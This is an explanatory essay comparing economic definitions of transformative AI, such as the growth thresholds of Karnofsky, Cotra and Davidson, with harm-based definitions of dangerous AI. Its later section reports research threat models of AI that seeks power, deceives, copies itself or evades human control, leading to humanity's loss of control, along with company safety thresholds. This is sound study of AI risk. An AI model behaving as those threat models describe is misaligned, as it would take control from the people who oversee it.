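# Transformative AI and Dangerous AI: Definitions by Economic Effect and by Potential Harm

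## Why define AI by its effects at all?

*Transformative AI* and *dangerous AI* are both terms for artificial intelligence powerful enough to matter to a whole society. Transformative AI causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and economists and forecasters often define it more precisely by a large, sustained rise in economic growth. Dangerous AI could cause severe harm, or help someone cause it, whatever its effect on the economy. The two definitions overlap, but a system can meet one without meeting the other. Forecasters need such definitions to say what they are predicting, companies to decide which models need extra safeguards, and legislators to decide which developers a law should bind.

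The terms "transformative AI" and "dangerous AI" both describe AI by its effects. The more familiar approach is to describe what kind of thing an advanced AI is, usually with the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system at least as able as people at nearly all mental work. This definition is hard to apply to a particular system, and other definitions use different criteria. A 1997 definition required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels instead of a single threshold and placed the ChatGPT of the time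 on the lowest.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that those levels combine performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead wanted a test in which one system must pass at least three of five set tasks, one of which is making a cup of coffee. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a new framework based on cognitive abilities. Two months later, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still called the term AGI "overloaded" and noted that some researchers doubt it names one coherent concept.

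### Four families of definition

AGI is the best known of many terms for advanced AI. Matthijs Maas reviewed these terms in 2023 for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. His *Concepts in advanced AI governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorts them into four families, based on what the system is, how people build it, how it affects society, and which dangerous or otherwise critical things it makes possible.

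Maas calls AGI, "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" *essence-based* terms. People recognise them, and they don't depend on any particular engineering method. Several leading companies also say they are trying to build AGI, so the public can use the word to ask whether it wants them to. These terms are vague, but vague terms can still be useful. Environmental law works even though nobody has settled the exact boundaries of "the environment". Maas's more serious objection is that what matters for safety and for law is what happens to people, and a system can do great damage without being general or resembling a human mind. A government that waits for AGI before acting may also never act, because observers tend to stop calling a system "real" AI once it is in everyday use.

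*Development-based* definitions identify advanced AI by the method used to build it. Maas counts eleven proposed routes, from *scaling* (training existing kinds of model with more computing power and data) to the digital emulation of a human brain. These definitions stay close to what engineers actually do and help regulators decide where to look, but they are only as sound as the guess about the route. Regulators can watch enormous data centres if progress needs them, but a small team could get there unobserved if progress needs only one good idea.

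The third family, *sociotechnical-change-based*, concerns how society changes and leaves both questions aside. It includes transformative AI and comparisons to electricity and the internal combustion engine. These comparisons give researchers historical cases to study, but can mislead them if AI behaves unlike earlier technologies. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, found "transformative" applied to everything from a modest reorganisation of industries to a new industrial revolution. Maas also notes that people may be able to judge whether a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy.

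*Risk-based* definitions apply earlier, as soon as a system has a critical capability, such as the ability to attack computer networks, help design a weapon or evade human control. Maas's family of risk-based definitions is broader than its name suggests. It also covers economic, legal, scientific and even moral capabilities, so it would include a conscious machine. Dangerous AI, as the term is used here, corresponds to the part of the family concerned with severe damage. These definitions remain difficult to apply because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

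The same term can belong to more than one family of definitions, which causes a good deal of confusion. Maas places AGI under essence when it means human-like breadth, and under social change when it means outcompeting people at paid work. "Frontier model" is even more ambiguous. It can mean a model trained with more than some amount of computation, a model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, or a highly capable model whose abilities could severely threaten public safety. Under the second definition, a model stops counting as a frontier model when a better one appears, although it can do exactly as much harm as before. Two people can agree that a law should cover "frontier models" and mean quite different models.

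### Building, studying and regulating

Maas asks what a definition is for, rather than choosing the best of the 101 definitions. He gives three answers: to build the technology, to study its effects on the world, and to regulate it. He matches builders mainly with definitions by essence or method, and people who study AI's consequences with definitions by social change or risk. Regulators can in principle use any family of definitions, but in practice those based on impacts and capabilities usually serve them better.

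A definition of AI that suits one user may not suit another. One definition in Maas's list describes transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. An economic historian could use this definition, but an engineer could not, since no laboratory test measures the growth of the world economy. A regulator could apply it only after the growth figures came in, when the software would already be in use everywhere. Defining AI as "a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks" would give the engineer a target, but the regulator would face a legal dispute over the word "most". In many countries, the judge would give the term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one specialists had in mind.

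The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose work Maas builds on, says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that a developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before building a model, whether the rule will apply. These requirements can conflict. For example, a fixed number is precise but inflexible, while a phrase such as "severely threatens public safety" is flexible but imprecise. A definition based on effects that have already occurred may suit historians, but it can't tell developers in advance whether a rule will apply.

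The choice of definition also matters outside the law. Maas cites research in which the definition of "AI research" changed the measures analysts use to judge which country is ahead. Other work he cites found that policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance, while AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function.

### What a system could do and what it has done

Economic definitions are usually based on *gross world product* (GWP), the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the same measure for one country. The growth rate is the percentage by which either total rises in a year, after adjusting for inflation. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and at that pace it doubles in about 23 years. At 10% it would double in a little over seven years, and at 30%, a tenfold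 acceleration, it would double in under three.

The definition of "tenfold acceleration" in Maas's list assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable to use it. The definition therefore concerns *potential effect*, what a system could do under stated conditions, rather than *realised effect*, what has actually happened. Software could meet the tenfold test on the day its developer finishes it, before it has had any effect on GWP. Other economic tests require the effect to have occurred. METR lists two that people have proposed for AGI, $100 billion in profits and world GDP growth of 10%.

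Harm, too, can be potential or realised. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic, in its recent proposal to Congress, set the threshold at models that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The word "threaten" makes this a test of potential harm, whereas a count of the dead after an incident would be a test of realised harm.

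| | Potential effect | Realised effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Economic test** | Software that would speed up world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it paid | World GDP grows by 10% in a year |
| **Harm test** | A model that threatens more than 50 deaths | An incident that kills more than 50 people |

Much of the disagreement over whether to define AI by its economic effects or by its harms is about which column of this table to use. People tend to compare harm that could happen with growth that has happened, and then conclude that harm gives the earlier warning. Harm appears earlier partly because they are comparing a possible effect with an actual one.

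The distance between the columns depends partly on how long people take to adopt a technology. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Surveys are a poor guide to the length of the delay. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They describe the second date as one that requires deployment, but both survey questions were about when such machines would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt them. The 69-year gap therefore does not measure adoption, and much of it may come from the wording of the two questions.

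### Compute as a stand-in

A regulator who wants to act before a model's release has no data on the economic growth or casualties it might cause, and may not trust tests of what it can do. Governments and companies have therefore turned to *compute thresholds*, which are set at a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, which gives lawyers the advance notice they ask for.

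The compute threshold stands in for both economic and harmful effects because more computation should mean a more capable model, and a more capable model should be able to do more good or harm. Maas warned in 2023 that compute "may be an unstable proxy" for the capabilities of concern, and the link between computation and capability has since weakened. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a law relying on 10^26 alone can miss capable models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations.

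Other measures taken from the training process have similar problems. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. It does not reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which includes writing code and solving science problems. Radar Digital gives an example from Anthropic's own data, in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability. The test set-ups differed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but loss alone would have shown almost no progress.

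Older laws have also relied on terms that matched their drafters' concerns until the technology changed. Maas recalls that US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

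### One model, two verdicts

The definitions can diverge widely. Suppose a small company trains a model for vaccine laboratories. The model can't draft a contract or plan a journey, but it is so good at troubleshooting work with viruses that a malicious amateur could use it to make a pathogen that would otherwise be out of reach. The company earns $20 million a year from the model. Gross world product is above $100 trillion, so those sales are less than one five-millionth of world output, too little to detect in its growth rate.

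This model is negligible by any economic test. Even if someone used it to release a pathogen that killed 200 people in one city, the effect on world output would not be visible. It is also not AGI, because it does only one thing. If its training took 10^23 operations, it is a thousand times below the 10^26 threshold. Under a harm-based definition, however, it qualifies once it has the dangerous ability, even if no one has misused it.

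One can also imagine the opposite case, in which software takes over the world's bookkeeping, customs forms and warehouse planning, and speeds up growth without giving anyone a new way to kill. But a system that useful might not stay that harmless, since general skill at planning and coding can also be put to bad uses.

An economist who ignores the virus model and a safety regulator who worries about it are both right, because the economist is judging economic effects and the regulator is judging danger. The practical question is which definition to use for which purpose, and that depends on what each kind of definition commits its users to. How did "transformative" come to mean a growth rate, and how much harm is "severe"? Could AI become dangerous well before it changes the economy, or without ever changing it? If AI throws a country into disorder for two years and output then recovers,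 has a transformation taken place? Forecasters need to know how much the wording changes their predicted dates, and what observation would show that AI had met the definition. Legislators have to turn a harm that has not happened into a threshold that a company can check, and might ask whether a threshold based on economic effects would work better.

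## What does "transformative AI" mean, and how did it become an economic measure?

Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to help decide where to give money. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its staff judge a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply. In US policy, they had discussed changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought AI's effects might need to be measured on a larger scale, and asked whether AI could compare with the most significant developments in history.

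Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition: AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the move to farming or the rise of industry. It doesn't mention output, wages or growth. It also leaves a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky acknowledged, so the same essay adds a more detailed definition. AI is transformative under the detailed definition if it passes any one of three tests:

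- A science test. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- A jobs test. AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
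- A surveillance and weapons test. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs test is the most plainly economic of these, and it has two versions, one based on jobs and the other on wages, that can give different answers. In an economy where six workers earn $5,000 a year and four earn $50,000, AI that can do the six low-paid jobs covers 60% of jobs but only 13% of wages. AI that can do three of the well-paid jobs covers 30% of jobs and 65% of wages. Both pass the test because Karnofsky joined the two versions with "and/or".

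The surveillance and weapons test does not depend on economic effects. A government could use AI to read every message and follow every citizen, and so make itself impossible to remove. Life there might change as much as it did when people moved from farms to factories, even if output stayed flat or fell. Karnofsky said that whether a leap in surveillance counted would depend on how it played out, but the test clearly allows for this case, as well as for transitions that almost everyone would regret.

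The tests also differ in when anyone could apply them. AI could pass the jobs test before any employer bought it, since the test measures what systems can do. AI can pass the surveillance and weapons test only if the transition happens. The science test requires both an ability and a later historical judgment, so a system might pass it decades before anyone could know. Karnofsky noted that neither the short nor the detailed definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do half the world's work but every government banned it, it would meet only the detailed definition.

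Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". A system that reads scientific papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology enormously while lacking most human abilities. Because the term includes such systems, there are many routes to transformative AI that do not require reproducing the whole of human thought. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because there were many routes to it.

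### How large a change?

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI." In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* suggested that this was partly because people who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually have a much smaller change in mind. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The chart omits the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history.

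Later definitions dropped two features of this clarification. First, Muehlhauser used several measures of how people live, rather than one measure of output. Second, a footnote explains that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect effects on this scale by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20 years, but thought there was a decent chance they would be more or less "locked in" by then. The forecast was therefore about when a transformation would become hard to avoid, which could be well before it happened.

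Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, kept the term similarly broad. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) used it for advanced AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, which CFG describes as a middle ground between competing definitions. The centre's *About us* page referred to systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Under Dafoe's definition, AI that could radically shift military power between states would qualify even if it had no effect on growth.

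### Half of all paid work

Forecasters struggled with wording this broad because survey respondents need to know what they are predicting. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. They acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had not agreed on how much change the threshold should require.

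The questionnaire avoided the term. Respondents estimated what percentage of "human tasks" AI could feasibly complete at least as well as a typical human, with "human tasks" meaning all the distinct tasks people are currently paid to do. The median estimate was 21.5% for 2018 and 60% for ten years later. The questions covered several thresholds (50%, 90% and 99% of tasks), which was sensible given the disagreement over where to draw the line.

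However, the survey's questions differed from the definition in two ways. They asked what was "feasible" for AI, whereas the definition's "replacing humans" refers to events in the labour market. They also counted tasks, where Karnofsky had counted jobs or wages. If every distinct task counts equally, fitting a dental crown has the same weight as driving a lorry, though far more people are paid to drive. A system could therefore manage half of all distinct tasks and still do much less than half of the world's work.

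Ross Gruetzemacher soon took a different approach in a paper with Jess Whittlestone. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses practically irreversible change as the test and treats a widespread rise in productivity as one indicator of such change. The forecasters at Open Philanthropy instead moved towards a single numerical measure.

### A tenfold acceleration

That number came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, whose 2020 report estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra used the tenfold definition in Maas's list, which assumes that the AI "is used everywhere" it would be profitable. The Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interview, explains where the factor of ten came from. The world economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and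 roughly 1% a year after it. It now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20% to 30%.

A constant growth rate *g* doubles output in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives these results:

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 |
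| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

At 0.1% annual growth, nobody would notice the economy growing in their lifetime. At 3%, people end up considerably richer than their parents. At 30%, the economy would be almost four times as large by the time a child born this year starts school, and about 700 times as large by the child's 25th birthday. It is hard to picture what such an economy would produce, which gives some sense of how extreme the threshold is.

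Judging transitions by growth rates rather than total growth makes a large difference. Eighty years of growth at 1% multiply output by about 2.2, while eighty years at 3% multiply it by more than 10. If we judged transitions by how much richer the world became, ordinary modern growth would already count as a bigger transition than the industrial revolution. Cotra's version avoids this result because it depends on a change in the growth rate.

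In the interview, Cotra described two views of a tenfold change in the pace of economic growth. One is that it is just a selected stretch of a long trend. The other is that such changes happen now and then, when the economy switches between distinct modes, as it did from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* gives figures that fit the second view. Economies grew by under 0.01% a year in the stone age, by less than 1% a year once people farmed, and by single-digit percentages after industry arrived. The next step in that series would be sustained double-digit growth.

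On the other view, growth has accelerated more or less smoothly all along, and the industrial revolution was a period when it ran above trend. In a simple model of this view, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 3% a year, output doubles in about 17 years, then again in about 8, then in about 4. The doubling times add up to only 33 years, at which point the formula gives infinite output. Cotra treated this kind of curve as a model that must eventually run into limits, so the 33 years is not a forecast. The definition of transformative AI works with either view, though on the smooth view a tenfold acceleration would continue an old pattern rather than start a new era, as it would on the first view.

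The most important words in Cotra's definition are those about profitable use. Cotra pointed out that the developers of such a system might not sell it, and might instead use it to gain a military advantage. Growth might then stay near 3%, but the system would still be transformative because the definition concerns potential growth. Many people who quote the 30% figure mistakenly treat it as a prediction of future GDP statistics.

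Cotra's report mainly estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train a model about as large as the human brain, rather than forecasting growth. It used that as a proxy for transformative ability. By 2022 Cotra had concluded that a less capable system might be enough, because one that was very good at software engineering could speed up the AI research needed to produce the system with the tenfold effect. Cotra described this as lowering the bar for what "transformative" means.

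### Tasks that AI could "readily" automate

A growth rate can mark the point at which AI becomes transformative, but it reveals little about the lead-up. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson wanted to know how long the world would spend between AI with a massive economic impact and AI that is "completely transformative". He decided against the obvious method of counting the years between 5% and 30% growth. Growth is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could hold back GDP even while AI's abilities grew explosively.

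The report instead measures the share of *cognitive tasks* that AI could readily automate, from 20% at the start to 100% at the end. Davidson defines each part of this phrase:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's work includes some, such as making sense of what the pipes look like.
- Each task has a weight equal to its economic value in 2020, so well-paid and widespread work counts for more.
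- "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone doing the task. A system that can do a job in a demonstration, but is too expensive to run a million times over, does not count.

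Davidson acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as automated driving, might cross a 5% threshold, and by 50% the effects might already be close to transformative. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so Davidson values 20% of their work at about $10 trillion a year.

This differs from Cotra's test, although both are about potential economic effects. An extra $10 trillion a year is a *level effect*, a single rise of about 10% in output. If normal growth is 3% and the whole increase came in one year, growth would be about 13% that year and could return to 3% the next. Spread over five years, the increase would raise annual growth to about 5%. Cotra's test requires a *growth effect*, in which output keeps rising at the faster rate. AI that automated a fifth of cognitive work would be an enormous event, but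 growth would not come near 30% unless the automated work included enough research to keep speeding up everything else.

### The economists' threshold

Academic economists took up the term a few years later. In a 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal listed seven groups of indicators, including productivity and wages, interest rates, the division of income between workers and owners of capital, and inputs such as computing power. They said that no one point on any of these would mark a sharp boundary. They chose no single threshold themselves but recorded some that others had proposed, including growth of at least 30% a year.

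The draft raises a good objection to measuring AI by its share of human tasks. People change what they do when machines take over part of it. Machines have probably automated more than 80% of the tasks that people performed in 1800, yet people still have plenty of work. Karnofsky and Davidson avoid this problem by using fixed lists of tasks from 2016 and 2020. That makes the percentage meaningful, but less so every year. By 2040, AI might be able to do everything on the 2016 list while most people earn a living from work that isn't on it.

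The draft also says that Karnofsky requires the transition to take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, a condition that is not in the 2016 definition. Economists have since made speed a standard part of how they describe the idea. In a 2026 open letter reported by AP, hundreds of economists warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The speed may matter as much as the eventual size to anyone who has to retrain or change a pension system.

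The final paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in *total factor productivity* past a numerical threshold. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more equipment don't explain. According to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), its growth must reach at least three to five times the historical average. AI might achieve that by creating radically new products, making mental work abundant, or making new kinds of organisation possible.

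"Three to five times" sounds like a third or a half of Cotra's tenfold acceleration, but the two multiply different things. In standard growth accounting,

growth of output = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour).

Suppose output grows by 3% a year, productivity contributes 1 percentage point of that, and owners of capital receive a third of income. If productivity growth rises to between 3% and 5%, output growth immediately rises to between 5% and 7%. The richer economy then builds more capital, which raises growth further. In the textbook model, each extra point of productivity growth eventually adds 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or 1.5 points, to output growth. Output then grows by between 6% and 9% a year and doubles every 8 to 12 years. This economy is transformed by the economists' definition, but its output growth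 is less than half the lower end of Cotra's range.

The gap narrows if AI can replace workers altogether, because labour's share of income may then shrink. Productivity growth is divided by that share to give long-run output growth, so if capital received 90% of income, each extra point of productivity growth would eventually add 10 points to output growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as algorithms that would fully automate labour if used, because they let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Output could then grow nearly as fast as the supply of computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. This is the same range as Cotra's, but it doesn't depend on a comparison with the industrial revolution.

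Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes his 2016 definition but sets a slightly higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, because transformative AI must be widely useful in the economy as well as intelligent. Two people who cite the same definition may therefore disagree about whether transformative AI or AGI will come first.

Today's economy is far from all these thresholds. The US policy research group EIG (2026) examines a rise in American productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which is about one and a half times the earlier rate. Tripling the earlier rate would bring it to 4.5%. The comparison is rough because productivity figures like these usually measure output per hour, not total factor productivity. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the rise. The rise began when investment in AI was still small, and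 its timing fits a pandemic-era increase in new businesses and job changes, though AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the rise lasts.

### Definitions that assume the answer

If AI counts as transformative only when it speeds up economic growth, economists can't usefully ask whether transformative AI will speed up growth, because the definition guarantees that it will. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, keep the question open by describing what the AI can do instead. They asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that a technology like Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and to work out what would follow. One contributor, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption could hold back innovation even with unlimited machine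 intelligence.

The same three economists have therefore used "transformative AI" to mean both a cause and its effect. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who moves between them could easily conclude that a data centre full of geniuses must, by definition, triple productivity growth.

*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines thresholds of AI ability, including one for "minimal AGI", by the economic changes that crossing them would cause. Imas argues against measuring what a single AI agent can do, because work gets done in organisations that compete with each other. The two abilities that matter in the paper's model are competence at individual skills, such as coding, and coordination, the ability of agents to work together. Firms normally stop growing when managing more people costs more than buying the work from outside. Agents that coordinate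 well enough could remove that limit and make the economy's firms very different.

This may explain why the wider economy looks "almost remarkably unchanged", as Imas puts it, despite exponential gains in what agents can do. Most benchmarks do not measure coordination. The approach also gives people an earlier sign to look for than a jump in GDP, since the model predicts that wages will change before employment or market structure does. But the thresholds depend on the model. If it is wrong about how firms respond, a system could cross a threshold and the economy might not change as predicted.

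### The versions compared

| Definition | Quantity | Size | Duration | Potential or realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, short version | None fixed | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not stated, but both models were permanent changes | Realised |
| Karnofsky, jobs test | Jobs or wages, as of 2016 | More than half | None | Potential |
| Karnofsky, surveillance and weapons test | None fixed | As in the short version | As in the short version | Realised |
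| Dafoe | Welfare, wealth or power | "Radical" | None | Potential |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Economically useful work | 50% or more | None | Realised in the definition, potential in the survey questions |
| Cotra | Growth of the world economy | Tenfold | No number of years | Potential |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | 20% at the start, 100% at the end | None, but adoption must be possible within a year | Potential |
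| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Economically valuable tasks | All | None | Potential |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth of total factor productivity | At least three to five times the historical average | No number of years | Realised |

The duration column is empty because none of these definitions specifies how many years of fast growth would be enough. A growth rate means little without a period attached to it, since an economy recovering from a war or a pandemic can grow very fast for a year.

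The narrower versions never replaced the broad one. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, still gives the 2016 definition and mentions state power and international security alongside the global economy. Karnofsky later used even looser wording. His Cold Takes blog post *Forecasting transformative AI* describes AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future" and focuses on systems that could automate all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

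### Why use an economic definition?

An economic definition makes disagreements more concrete. Historians could argue for years over whether society had changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, but they would have much less to argue about if the question were whether world output grew by 20% last year. Economic measures also fit into models. Davidson's framework, for example, can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP, or when GDP might grow by 30% a year. As Davidson says, it can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, or whether AI will kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because the model doesn't represent either.

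Growth rates also let forecasters compare the effects of technologies as different as farming, steam power and AI across centuries. They can extend the historical curve without knowing anything about AI, and use the result to check more detailed predictions. These comparisons are inexact, because nobody measured world output in 1700, so the 0.1% figure is a reconstruction, and modern statistics also have gaps. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that GDP misses much of AI's effect, including free digital services and improvements in quality. An acceleration from 0.1% to 1% is large enough to detect despite considerable measurement error, but a threefold rise in productivity growth might not be.

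The definition's other attraction is that it is neutral about the form AI takes, as Cotra wanted. The tenfold test applies equally to one giant model and to thousands of specialised ones. It also does not depend on whether people use the AI well or badly, so a company that sells its system to hospitals and a government that keeps the same system for its army both have transformative AI. People who disagree about whether AI will be good for humanity can still use the term in the same way, which is useful when they are trying to agree on when it will arrive.

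These advantages are hard to combine. Cotra's test is neutral between uses because it concerns potential growth, which no statistical office measures. The economists' test relies on measurable productivity, so it is not neutral. If the army keeps the system, productivity may never rise and the test may never be met. Measured growth can also come too late to help, which is why the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has criticised GDP as a guide to AI timelines.

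For Open Philanthropy's original purpose, I think the potential version is the better choice, since a grantmaker wants to act before the growth arrives.

None of the later economic definitions includes anything like Karnofsky's surveillance and weapons test. AI that was useful only for watching and controlling people would not raise world growth tenfold, even if every government bought it. Under Cotra's definition, it would therefore not be transformative, no matter how much it changed the lives of the people living under it.

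## What does "dangerous AI" mean when it is defined by harm?

Definitions of *dangerous AI* are based on the harm a system could do, so they can cover the surveillance AI that Cotra's test leaves out. Researchers proposed several of these definitions before most AI companies had written their own. Some describe an outcome, some a type of system, and some a set of abilities.

### Research definitions

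*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) calls an AI system *prepotent* if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if not even everyone alive acting together could then stop or reverse the change. The definition doesn't require the change to be bad. But humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so Critch and Krueger argue that a system that transformed the planet without great care for human needs would probably leave it uninhabitable. They call a prepotent system *misaligned* if humanity could not survive its deployment.

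Critch and Krueger measure impact against events like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so any prepotent system would also be transformative in Karnofsky's broad sense. They further require that humanity be unable to stop the system even if everyone agreed to, which makes the test very demanding. Suppose a government uses AI to watch every citizen and crush all opposition. The citizens can't remove the government, but its officials could still turn the system off, so it is not prepotent.

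Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a type of system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. The system also makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it could achieve by gaining power over people. None of these properties is a harm. Carlsmith introduces harm later, in a six-step argument that ends with humanity permanently losing control of its future. One step is that some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about a 5% chance of this loss of control by 2070, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

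In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, Toby Shevlane and colleagues (2023) list nine dangerous capabilities a model might have, including cyberattack, deception, persuasion, helping people acquire weapons, and spreading copies of itself. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if it were capable enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of society, such as a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of the public. Surveillance AI that kept a dictator in power could therefore count as highly dangerous.

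The hypothetical virus-laboratory model, which could help a malicious amateur make a pathogen, can count as dangerous under one definition but not another. It isn't prepotent, because it wouldn't transform the planet, and it isn't one of Carlsmith's systems, because it makes no plans of its own. Shevlane and colleagues would call it highly dangerous if the pathogen could kill tens of thousands of people. The definitions differ because Critch and Krueger were looking for technology that could end humanity, while Shevlane and colleagues were advising developers on which models to test and how.

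### How much harm is severe?

AI companies decide what to test using safety policies that combine a list of capabilities with a scale of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers lesser harms.

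OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, figures that follow California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. An incident that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would meet this threshold but not the one in the older framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework in May, it described the older one as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

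Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, refers to "severe harm" without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for risks that are "significant" but not severe. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and models capable enough that Google can't rule out that they will undermine human control. This is sensible, since an attack doesn't have to kill thousands to be worth preventing. But without figures, an outsider can't tell which tier would include an attack that killed 300 people.

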